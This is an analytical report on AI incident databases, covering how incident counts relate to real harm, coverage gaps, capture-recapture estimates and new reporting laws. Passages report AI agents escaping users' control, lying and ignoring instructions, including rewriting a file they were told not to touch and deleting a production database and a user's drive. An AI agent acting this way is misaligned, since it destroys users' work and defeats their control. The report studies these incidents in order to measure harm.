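The rise in July is especially hard to interpret. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems in mid-July, and Anthropic disclosed its own cases at the end of the month. Publicity about agents may have encouraged people to post experiences they would otherwise have kept to themselves. New models or heavier use of agents could also have increased the number of cases, and the monthly totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

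The Observatory's count of 1,600 cases is also not a count of harmful incidents. The OECD's summary describes systems that escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully, and an agent can do any of the first three without hurting anyone. For example, if an agent rewrites a file that a programmer told it not to touch, and the programmer notices at once and restores the old version, the agent has disobeyed but the programmer loses only a few minutes. The Observatory could reasonably record this as a loss of control, while the AIID's editors would probably treat it as a product error because it caused no more than ordinary inconvenience.

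Such minor episodes are still worth collecting. The same disobedience could cause serious harm if the agent had access to a hospital's records or a company's payments, and readers of a list limited to harmful cases would get little warning of this. But adding the Observatory's total to the AIID's would be a mistake, as would using the ratio between them to measure how many harms the AIID misses.

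The two kinds of count are easy to mix up in AIM. On 29 August it added the Observatory's July figures as a single entry, with an automated explanation that the article described multiple harms that had already happened. The entry counts as one event, although the summary mentions more than 300 "real-world incidents". Neither number measures how many people or companies suffered harm.

Most of the Observatory's cases come from people doing ordinary work, which makes them useful evidence that AI systems misbehave outside tests. Shaffer-Shane, a policy manager at the Centre, told Eastern Eye that people sometimes assume they misbehave only in tests. But the work in these cases is mostly programming. An agent that handles claims for an insurer could fail just as often, and the Observatory would have no record of it unless an employee posted about it.

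## Do rising incident counts mean rising harm?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor (AIM) have both been recording more incidents. This may mean that AI is doing more harm, as writers often conclude, but a count can also rise because people use AI more, because journalists take more interest in its failures, or because a database has changed how it collects incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, 29 gave the highest possible rating to the need for better ways to estimate how different types of incident change over time.

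### How fast the counts are rising

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the AIID's count at 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The pace seems to have quickened since. The AIID's editors created 336 new incident numbers between the start of February and 21 September 2026, almost as many as the count for all of 2025.

However, these figures don't measure quite the same thing. An incident gets its number when an editor creates its entry, which may be long after the harm. Of the first 25 incidents in Atherton's list for February to April 2026, seven happened in 2025 and two in 2024. The same batch includes a Croatian deepfake from 2023 and a sinus operation from 2022 in which a navigation system allegedly gave the surgeon faulty guidance. Our World in Data warns that the AIID keeps updating its totals for past years, so published figures may soon be out of date.

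Late additions can hide growth as well as exaggerate it. If Stanford's researchers counted both years in early 2026, the 2024 total included an extra year of late additions, and the real increase in entries is probably larger than 55%. A fair comparison would count each year's incidents after the same delay. Mengesha and colleagues' software counts a period's incidents three months after the period ends. That allows for slow news coverage, but it is too short to have included the Croatian deepfake, which took the editors at least two years to find.

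AIM's monthly count reached 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326, according to the online publication ComplexDiscovery. If those six months ended in January, the other five averaged about 304, so quoting January alone would overstate the typical monthly count for that period.

The monitor has grown faster since then. The OECD's front page showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 12 November 2026 and about 19,533 on 2 December, an increase of 598 in 20 days, or roughly 900 a month. That figure includes hazards, whereas Help Net Security describes January's 435 as incidents, so comparing the two doesn't show that incidents doubled. If incidents still make up about 63% of entries, as they did in spring, the monitor was adding about 570 a month by November, roughly 30% more than in January. This estimate is approximate because the OECD has also been revising older entries.

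### Use, risk and reporting

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely the harm is to be reported. In the simplest case they multiply:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Multiplying exposure (the number of occasions on which a harm could occur) by the harm rate (the number of harms per occasion) gives the number of harms. Multiplying that by the reporting probability (the share of harms that become entries) gives the number of entries. The formula assumes one entry per recorded harm, so duplicates and composite narratives have to be removed first.

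The table below uses invented figures for a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | Tripled |
| Harms per million uses | 20 | 10 | Halved |
| Harms | 200 | 300 | Up by half |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% | Doubled |
| Database entries | 10 | 30 | Tripled |

The number of entries triples, but cases of harm rise by only half, and the risk of harm per use halves. The entries alone don't show the lower risk, which matters most to someone deciding whether to trust the chatbot, or the 100 extra cases, which matter to a hospital that has to treat the victims.

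The same arithmetic applies to the AIID's 55% rise. If the reporting probability stayed the same, harm also rose by 55%. If the reporting probability rose by 55%, harm did not increase. If it fell by a quarter, perhaps because editors became stricter or journalists lost interest, harm roughly doubled.

Databases that miss almost all harms can still show correctly whether harm is growing, as long as the reporting probability stays the same. If only 1% of harms become entries in both years, entries will rise in proportion to harms. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel out in a comparison between two periods, provided the measurement method stays fixed. However, the reporting probability has probably not been stable.

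### More crashes, but fewer per mile

Automated vehicles are a rare case in which researchers can separate the three factors. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and it had specified consequences, such as property damage, an airbag deployment or someone going to hospital. Companies must report these crashes whether or not the news covers them, so changes in news coverage should have little effect on the count.

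Mengesha and colleagues found 537 matching crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage rather than injury. On a chart of crashes alone, automated vehicles would appear to have become almost twice as dangerous in a year. But the researchers estimate that the vehicles also drove more than three times as far:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | Up 90% |
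| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million | Up 228% |
| Crashes per million miles | about 9.4 | about 5.5 | Down 42% |

The crash figures come straight from the mandatory register. The researchers had to estimate the miles because they found no published totals for the whole industry by calendar year:

1. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade body, put the industry's running total at 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. By assuming steady growth between these dates, the researchers got about 57 million miles for 2024. This implies a running total of about 113 million by the end of that year.
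2. Waymo, the largest operator, announced that it had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. Steady growth between the two would put it at about 170 million by the end of December 2025.
3. To scale this up to the whole industry, the researchers used two estimates of Waymo's share. Waymo had driven about 49% of the industry's miles by May 2025, and it accounted for 68% of the crash reports. The lower share gives an industry total of about 347 million miles and the higher one about 250 million, so they settled on roughly 300 million.
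4. Subtracting the 113 million miles driven before 2025 leaves 187 million for the year.

The weakest step is the estimate of Waymo's share. Its share of crashes matches its share of miles only if its cars crash about as often as everyone else's, and the 49% may have been out of date by December because Waymo was growing quickly. But the crash rate falls with either figure, from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to about 4.4 in 2025 using the 49% share alone, or about 7.5 using the 68% share alone. For the rate not to have fallen, Waymo would need to have driven at least about 77% of the industry's miles to date.

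Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation that allowed the mileage figures to be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It gave a 91% probability that exposure had risen while harm per mile fell, which they call "mitigating", and a 2.1% probability that both had risen, which they call "escalating". In the remaining 6.9% of cases, at least one trend was too flat to classify.

The number of crashes still almost doubled, so in this case a rising count did mean rising harm from automated vehicles, though not that the vehicles were getting more dangerous. The researchers say that judging the vehicles' overall effect on road safety would also require subtracting the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same journeys. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash to the register and that early reports may be incomplete.

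Few other AI harms have a measure of exposure as convenient as miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or in deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. This is a serious limitation for the AIID in particular, because its largest category of new incidents between February and April 2026 was scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media (22 of 109).

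### How news attention changes the counts

News attention can raise AIM's total even when nobody has suffered harm. Six of the 17 entries at the top of the OECD's front page on 2 December 2026 were hazards, and four of those were financial warnings. A former OpenAI researcher predicted a collapse in asset prices, Denmark's central bank warned of cyber and market risks, the ratings agency Fitch published a stress test, and a British regulator told banks to prepare for AI that could break their encryption. AIM also classed Nvidia and SpaceX's plan to put a data centre into orbit as a hazard. As AI becomes more important to the economy, more institutions will issue such warnings, and each can add to the total.

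Attention can also change what people call an AI incident. On the same page, AIM listed the arrest of an Indiana state trooper on charges of misusing an AI-powered licence-plate reader, in part to track her ex-husband's car. Police could misuse their databases long before those databases used AI. If journalists and suppliers describe more and more ordinary software as AI, familiar kinds of misconduct will appear as AI incidents, even if they have not become more common.

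Comparing incidents with all AI news helps account for growth in AI coverage. The OECD says on its front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a conference presentation on the monitor, reported in January 2026 that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI-related events remained stable. The two statements may cover different periods, but both suggest that stories about harm have grown no faster than other stories about AI.

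The number of AI events AIM records can rise while the share it records falls. As an invented example, if AIM examined 500 events a day and recorded 16, the share would be 3.2%. If it later examined 1,000 a day and recorded 30, the count would have risen by 88% but the share would have fallen to 3%.

The stable share is good evidence against the idea that journalists have turned against AI and are seeking out its failures more than before. It is much weaker evidence about harm. AI news includes product launches and investments, so a surge in business coverage would lower the share even if harm did not fall. News about AI may also be growing because people use AI more, in which case harm could grow at the same pace. The share would then stay stable, as it would if journalists were simply writing more about AI.

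The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also reports shares, with some of its 14 themes taking up a growing part of the coverage and others a shrinking one. A theme's share can fall even as its number of stories rises. Suppose that 20 of 100 stories in one year concern privacy, and 40 of 300 do so a few years later. Privacy's share has fallen from 20% to about 13%, although the number of stories has doubled. The OECD describes themes with falling shares as receiving "comparatively less coverage", which does not mean that they cause less harm.

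The AIID shows a longer shift in the subjects reported. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) used software to group the database's reports from 1996 to 2024 by subject. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018. Stories about robots then declined sharply, while those about self-driving cars kept increasing. By 2019 systems that affected large numbers of people, such as predictive policing, were getting more attention. In 2023 there was a surge of reports about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, and about other generative AI, including deepfakes.

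Chen and her co-authors were students, and their analysis had not been peer-reviewed. They also counted reports rather than incidents, so a heavily covered incident counts many times. But they interpreted the decline in robot stories as a change in journalists' interests, and nothing in their data suggests that robots had stopped hurting people. Part of the later surge must be real, though, since nobody could have been harmed through ChatGPT before it existed.

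Fading attention can also push counts down. Mengesha and colleagues include novelty and "fashionable domains" among the features that make an incident likely to be recorded, and novelty fades as similar incidents recur. The first lawyer to file a brief full of invented court decisions may make national news, while the hundredth may get a paragraph in a legal newsletter that none of the AIID's contributors reads. If such cases became five times as common while the chance of recording each one fell by four-fifths, the count would not change. A flat count for a well-known type of failure is therefore poor evidence that anyone has fixed it.

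### Breaks caused by the databases themselves

The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. Part of the growth in 2023 was probably just the database recovering from that low count. A chart that starts in 2022 and attributes all later growth to generative AI, because ChatGPT was released that November, would therefore probably overstate the technology's effect.

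More thorough searching, by contrast, raises the count. In early 2026 Atherton was searching news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe for incidents the AIID had missed. At least nine of the 109 new incidents were alleged deepfake promotions from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, many of them for medical products. One used the footballer Luka Modrić. These entries make the database less dependent on English-language news, but they also raise its scam counts for 2023, 2024 and 2025, even though no new scams took place. If the editors concentrate on another region next year, the Balkan figures may appear to fall.

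AIM changed more sharply in November 2024, when the OECD replaced its detection software. The earlier system was trained on 766 example sentences about incidents and 996 that only resembled them. Its broad definition of an incident covered unexpected events in which an AI system merely departed from its expected performance. It also counted very simple statistical credit scoring as AI. The language models that replaced it apply the OECD's 2024 definitions.

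The earlier system may also have raised many false alarms. In testing, 89% of the sentences it flagged described incidents, but the test contained 245 incidents and only 94 similar sentences that weren't incidents. In the daily news, stories without an AI incident far outnumber those with one, so even a low error rate could have filled the monitor with irrelevant entries.

The OECD is reprocessing everything from before November 2024 with the new method to make the series consistent. Its methodology page described this work as under way in September 2025 and still used that wording in December 2026, so it is unclear how much of the older record the OECD has finished.

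The totals suggest that the revision has been large. AIM had 12,883 entries in August 2024 and 14,530 in spring 2026, a net gain of about 1,650 in more than a year and a half. But by late 2025 it was adding about 300 a month, which would produce that gain in half a year. The OECD most likely removed or merged thousands of older entries. If so, charts of the same months in 2022 or 2023 could look very different depending on when someone downloaded the data.

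Claims that AIM's monthly count has multiplied since 2022 need particular care because some of the growth may reflect the new software, and nobody outside the OECD can easily tell how much. Comparisons between 2025 and 2026 are safer. The methodology page named the same three language models on both dates, so there is no sign of another change of method.

### The case that part of the rise is real

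The best argument that harm is really increasing starts with the growth in AI use. According to figures from Stanford's report, cited by ComplexDiscovery, generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, and 88% of surveyed organisations now use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents, reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025.

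If use also quadrupled, the harm rate would have to fall by three-quarters to keep total harm level, which would be a large drop for one year. The crash rate for automated vehicles fell by 42%, but the number of crashes still almost doubled. In the chatbot estimate, the rate of poor responses to conversations about self-harm also fell while their number rose. Spending is only a rough guide to use, since prices change and much of the money may go on harmless tasks. Still, with so many more people and companies using AI, total harm has probably increased.

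Some harms also depend on abilities that earlier systems lacked. Atherton noticed an increase in failures of AI agents and similar software in early 2026. One agent reportedly deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS while working on a different task, and another reportedly wiped a user's D: drive when it was supposed to clear a cache. A chatbot that only writes text cannot do either by itself. Publicity may explain part of the increase, but the number of agents with permission to delete files has grown from almost nothing, so accidental deletions have almost certainly increased too.

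Trout and colleagues argue that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death cases of 2025 and 2026. They say models have become more accurate, but their reliability has improved more slowly than their capabilities, so companies trust them with tasks where mistakes do more harm. This is plausible, but the two examples don't establish it. As a record grows, its worst case tends to become more severe even if incidents in general do not. Fatal crashes involving driver-assistance software also happened well before 2022, so the pattern fits chatbots better than AI in general. Several of the contributors work for insurers, which have a commercial interest in the subject.

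On this evidence, total harm from AI has probably increased, and harm from automated vehicle crashes clearly has. It is unknown how much of the 55% rise in AIID incidents reflects that increase. Harm could have risen by more than 55% if the harms that no longer make the news have grown fastest.

Researchers could better judge whether harm is rising by keeping the chance that an incident gets reported as steady as possible. They might follow the same newspapers over several years, apply one set of rules to every article, and allow each year the same time for late reports. Any rise that remained could still reflect journalists' changing interests, so it would help to look separately at harms the press has always covered, such as deaths that lead to a lawsuit. If those deaths rose along with everything else, press attention would be a less convincing explanation. But such cases are still few.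 AIM has only a handful of individual American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, so one lawsuit more or less would change the trend.

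## Can the size of the gaps be measured?

The gaps can be measured for a few kinds of harm. The direct method is to find a source that counts a harm more completely than a news-based database does, then calculate what share of those cases the database holds for the same place and period. If courts dealt with 200 cases of some harm in a year and the AI Incident Database (AIID) had ten of them, its coverage would be 5%. Both sources have to define the harm the same way. The other source will also miss some cases, so true coverage is often lower than the calculated figure.

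The simplest comparison is with the mandatory register of automated-vehicle crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found four matching AIID incidents in 2024 and four in 2025, while the register's count rose from 537 to 1,021. Coverage fell from about 0.7% to 0.4%. Four incidents a year are too few for a precise figure, and one entry can cover several crashes, but the fall suggests that coverage may change from year to year.

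### Fabricated citations in court

Since 2023, courts have dealt with filings that cite decisions a chatbot invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public list of the resulting rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mostly includes only cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material. The AIID's 2026 guide uses a similar test, under which an invented decision normally becomes an incident once a lawyer files it. The two collections are therefore easier to compare than most.

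Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin's list held about 712 decisions worldwide at the end of December 2025. About 90% of them, or roughly 640, were written that year. The AIID recorded 362 incidents of every kind for 2025. Even if all 362 had involved fabricated citations, the database would have covered only about 57% of the 2025 decisions on the list.

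Figures from 2026 put a much lower ceiling on the AIID's coverage. Charlotin's list had reached 2,184 cases by 12 October, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company Vaquill (2026). It had therefore grown by about 155 cases a month since December. The largest category of new AIID incidents between February and April had 22, so the AIID added at most 22 fabricated-citation incidents in that period if they all belonged to one category. Charlotin's list would have grown by about 470 in three months at its average rate, so the AIID's coverage was probably no more than about 5%.

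This ceiling depends on steady growth in the list. If the list grew at half its average rate in those months, the ceiling would be about 9%. Actual coverage could be well below either figure, because 22 is the largest number of such incidents that the category totals allow.

The list has gaps too. If neither the judge nor the other side checks a citation, the court won't rule on it. A case can also settle before the court decides whether an allegation is true. Charlotin tries to be exhaustive but says he does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings.

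The cases that do reach a ruling may also be unrepresentative. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analysed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. These lawyers may rely more on chatbots or have fewer people to check a draft. Alternatively, large firms may make the same mistakes but catch them before they lead to a ruling. The rulings don't show which explanation is right.

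Low coverage matters less for understanding how incidents happen than for estimating how common they are. A lawyer can learn enough about how fake citations get into a filing from a few dozen well-documented incidents, but Charlotin's list is a better source for how common such citations are.

### Fraud complaints and device reports

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints, including 22,364 with AI-related information. Reported losses in those AI-related complaints totaled $893 million. Investment fraud was the largest type, with 4,356 complaints and $632 million in losses.

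Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for investment scams that used deepfakes against people in the United States, and found 21 incidents for 2025. Dividing 21 by the FBI's 4,356 complaints gives a coverage of about 0.5%, but the two numbers count different things. A complaint usually concerns one victim, while an AIID incident can cover a campaign with thousands of victims. The FBI's label also seems broader than deepfakes, because its report describes scammers who use AI to write thousands of different messages.

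The FBI's count is also incomplete, because a victim has to notice or suspect AI before mentioning it. The FBI notes that losses to all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is probably true, but the gap between $632 million and $8 billion doesn't prove it, because some of those frauds may not have used AI.

People aged 60 or over made 20% of all complaints to the FBI but only 14% of those labelled as AI-related. Scammers may use AI against them less often, or older victims may be less likely to recognise a cloned voice or a generated video. If the second explanation is right, the FBI's records have the same attribution problem as the incident databases.

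The AIID's coverage therefore depends heavily on which frauds the researcher counts:

| What counts as the total for 2025 | Total | The AIID's 21 incidents as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-fraud complaints that mention AI | 4,356 | about 0.5% |
| All complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud | 61,559 | about 0.03% |
| Estimated victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud | about 1.24 million | about 0.002% |

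The second row assumes that every cryptocurrency investment fraud used AI. Mengesha and colleagues consider this total because the FBI associates such frauds with synthetic media, though they acknowledge that nobody can tell how many involved deepfakes. The third row also assumes, based on the older surveys of consumer fraud, that only about one victim in 20 complains. The highest estimate of coverage is almost 300 times the lowest, but all three are well under 1%, so the AIID clearly records very few of these frauds individually.

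Medical device reports could provide another comparison. US law requires manufacturers to tell the Food and Drug Administration when one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and some of these devices use AI. A researcher could check how many of the reports about AI devices match incidents in the AIID, such as the sinus operation in which a navigation system allegedly misled the surgeon.

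A report about a device that uses AI isn't necessarily about a failure of the AI. For example, a scanner can injure a patient because a part comes loose. Counting every report about such devices would therefore include many ordinary faults, and it would still miss any wrong diagnosis that the doctor never traced to the software. To get a usable total, someone would have to read the reports and decide what the AI contributed, and many reports may not include that information.

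### Estimating a total from two lists

Most AI harms have no such second source to serve as a total. Capture–recapture is a method for estimating a total from two incomplete lists. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If 30% of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish in the pond. Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning to overlapping lists of patients.

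The formula is:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of entries in the two lists, m is the number of entries they share, and N is the estimated total, including cases in neither list.

Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 are in both. The first database has 60 of the second's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all incidents, the total would be 300 divided by 0.3, or 1,000. Together the two databases have 440 distinct incidents, so 560 would be missing from both.

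The calculation assumes that being in one list does not make an incident any more likely to be in the other. Suppose the true total is still 1,000, but both databases rely on the same newspapers and therefore share 120 incidents:

| | Independent lists | Lists with shared news sources |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the first list | 300 | 300 |
| Entries in the second list | 200 | 200 |
| Entries in both | 60 | 120 |
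| Different incidents recorded | 440 | 380 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 500 |
| Estimated number missing from both | 560 | 120 |
| True number missing from both | 560 | 620 |

When the databases share sources, they miss more incidents, but the method gives a much lower estimate of how many they miss because the extra overlap makes both lists look nearly complete.

The AIID and the OECD's monitor (AIM) probably have this problem, because their news sources overlap. Both are likely to pick up a lawsuit that 50 outlets report and to miss a case that only one local newspaper covers, so an estimate based on their shared entries would tend to be too low.

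Missed matches between entries, by contrast, inflate the estimate. The AIID's entry on the Almendralejo images and AIM's entry on the resulting fine are dated two years apart, so a program that matched entries by date would treat them as unrelated. If researchers recognised only 30 of the 60 genuine matches in the example with independent lists, their estimate would double to 2,000. Duplicate entries in AIM would also inflate the estimate unless the researchers merged them first.

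### Harms that neither list is likely to hold

Even two independent lists with perfect matching can give a badly wrong total if some harms are much easier to record than others. In another invented example, there are 1,000 conspicuous harms and 9,000 hidden ones. Each list independently picks up half of the conspicuous harms but only 1% of the hidden ones:

| | Conspicuous harms | Hidden harms | Both kinds together |
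|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Entries in each list | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| Entries in both lists, on average | 250 | 0.9 | about 251 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 9,000 | about 1,390 |

Combining the two kinds gives an estimate of about 1,390, less than a seventh of the true total. Nearly all the overlap between the lists comes from conspicuous harms, so the lists look more complete than they are.

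Estimating each kind of harm separately solves the problem in theory, but the lists would share only about one hidden harm, and by chance they could share none or two. The estimate would be 8,100 if they shared one and 4,050 if they shared two. If they shared none, the formula would give no answer. The method is therefore least reliable for the harms that databases miss most.

The estimate excludes harms that had no chance of entering either list, such as those in private chatbot conversations that nobody reports. At best, researchers could use the AIID and AIM to estimate how many incidents the press reported or might have reported. Because the two databases share sources, the result would probably be a lower bound even on that number, provided that the researchers matched the entries accurately.

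Lists that find harms in different ways would give a better estimate. Charlotin's list depends on court rulings, so comparing it with the AIID should be more informative than comparing the AIID with AIM. A ruling that gets press coverage is still more likely to be in both, though. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them. AIAAIC could be the third, but it too relies heavily on public reporting. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 epidemiology paper by McCarty and others on capture–recapture, but they don't apply the method to AI incidents.

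### When to abstain

Instead of estimating every total, Mengesha and colleagues set out when a researcher should decline to give one. They rank the possible sources of evidence and use the best available:

1. Copy the number from an authoritative source, such as a mandatory register.
2. Work it out from indirect evidence, such as a survey or the total for a broader kind of harm.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
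4. Abstain.

The researchers abstain if the highest value in the plausible range is more than 100 times the lowest. When they use database entries to judge a trend in harm, they also abstain if either period has fewer than three full matches. They treat abstention as a finding because it shows where better data is needed.

The minimum of three excludes the weakest claims, but those that meet it can still be unreliable. An increase from three entries to six could easily be due to chance or one enthusiastic contributor.

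Deepfake investment scams pass that test, with 13 matching AIID incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025. But a language model estimated that the 2025 incidents had anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims, so the researchers turned to the FBI's figures. Complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, and from this they judged, with low confidence, that harm from deepfake scams had increased too. They could not compare complaints about AI itself because the FBI first counted them separately in its 2025 report.

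The researchers found it harder to estimate exposure, meaning how often scammers approached Americans with a deepfake, including failed attempts. Security companies reported large increases in deepfakes, including a fourfold rise worldwide between 2023 and 2024, but none of these figures measured attempted investment scams in the United States. The number of American adults online has been stable since 2023, so using it to measure exposure would miss any increase in the number of scams each person saw.

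Mengesha and colleagues suspect that scam attempts grew faster than losses, which would mean people were getting better at avoiding the scams. They left the trend unclassified because this was only a best guess. Their decision seems right, since a company or government could easily cite such a classification as proof that people were coping.

The proposed measure of exposure to voice-clone fraud has a similar weakness. In this fraud, scammers imitate the voice of a relative in trouble who needs money. The FBI describes it as a form of "distress" scam, a category in which victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating exposure by combining census figures on age with surveys of how many people encounter scams. That would give the number of people at risk but not how many calls they receive. If losses rose only because scammers called the same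 people five times as often, the fraud would wrongly appear to have become more effective.

The researchers also abstained on wrongful arrests caused by mistaken facial recognition. They found six matching AIID incidents in each of 2022 and 2024, while the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, had documented two cases in each year. A specialist list is therefore not always more complete than the AIID. Some AIID incidents may also involve several people, since the researchers' estimate for 2024 was between 15 and 71.

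Both lists depend on cases that reached court or the press. The researchers noted that seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023. State and local police run most such searches, but nobody systematically counts theirs. The true number of wrongful arrests could be anywhere from a handful to some unknown fraction of a very large number of searches, a range too wide to support an estimate.

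### How doubt enters a classification

When there is enough evidence to attempt a classification, Mengesha and colleagues run a simulation like the one for automated vehicles. For both exposure and harm per use, they take the absolute difference between the share of runs in which the trend rises and the share in which it falls. The difference is 1 if the trend moves in the same direction in every run and 0 if it rises as often as it falls. They then multiply the two differences.

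For example, suppose exposure rises in 90% of runs and falls in 10%, a difference of 0.8, while harm per use rises in 70% and falls in 30%, a difference of 0.4. Multiplying the differences gives 0.32, so the researchers would assign 32% of the probability to the four possible classifications and 68% to "unclassifiable". Without this step, the simulation would give every run one of the four classifications and make the evidence look stronger than it was. The percentages still depend on the researchers' own rough estimates of the margins of error.

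The choice of sources can matter more than these margins. In an April 2026 draft, Mengesha and colleagues classed chatbot responses to self-harm as escalating, meaning that both exposure and harm per use had risen. They estimated harm from AIM's entries, and exposure from the number of Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, which they put at 64 million in 2024 and 88 million in 2025. Their later estimate from OpenAI's data implies that the share of relevant conversations with an undesired response fell from 60% to about a third. On those figures, harm per use fell over the same two years, so the problem would count as mitigating.

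### Why one multiplier does not work

An estimate of underreporting for one type of incident may not fit another. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, about seven times the losses reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation seems to have used the same multiplier for both, but the right one for AI-enabled fraud is probably higher, because victims have to recognise that AI was used as well as report the crime.

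The differences are much larger for the AIID. Its count of fabricated citations would have to be multiplied by at least about 20 to match Charlotin's list, if the 5% ceiling is right. Its count of deepfake investment scams would have to be multiplied by about 200 to match the complaints that mention AI, and by about 59,000 to match the largest estimate of victims. Multiplying the AIID's whole total by any one of these numbers would give a precise-looking but meaningless figure. Researchers can estimate coverage for one kind of harm at a time, where a court, regulator or complaints office keeps a better record, but they have no sound basis for extending the result to harms that nobody else counts.

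## Which new reporting channels would narrow the gaps?

The register of automated-vehicle crashes is more complete than the news because companies must report crashes that no journalist covers. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report other kinds of failure. These laws mainly narrow the disclosure gap, which consists of harms that a company knows about but doesn't report to anyone outside.

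However, disclosure is only one of six filters. In the invented example of a hidden harm, more than 92% of cases are filtered out at detection, attribution or recording, so even perfect disclosure would not reveal them.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier (the most powerful) models | Developers of frontier models |
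| What they report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
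| Start | High-risk rules begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | In force | 1 January 2027 |
| Must the recipient publish individual reports? | No | No | No | No |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers the widest range of harms. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition still excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

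The reporting duty could cover the biased credit-scoring model, which has almost no chance of reaching a news-based database. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and discrimination by such a model could count as a breach of fundamental rights. The supplier must also collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout its lifetime, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Those data could reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see, so the Act may improve detection as well as disclosure. After reporting an incident, the supplier must investigate it and take corrective action.

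None of this is likely to happen soon. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its start date of 2 August 2026, but its duty on providers of high-risk systems has little practical effect until the classification rules apply, so authorities will probably receive few reports before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

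The July amendments also changed who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will receive them when one company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office must then inform the authority in the provider's country. The text doesn't explicitly require the Office to inform the authority in the country where the harm occurred, which would have received the report directly under the ordinary procedure.

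Article 55 already applies, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It binds the company that provides the model but not the businesses that use it. An insurer whose claims software went wrong would have no duty under Article 55, even if the software ran on one of these models.

Reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish them. Confidential reports don't fill gaps in the databases, because neither the AIID's contributors nor AIM's software can see them. The European Commission has drafted a standard reporting form for Article 73 and wants it to be consistent with the OECD's common reporting framework. If authorities later released anonymised reports in a common format, the databases could use them without guessing basic facts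 from news articles.

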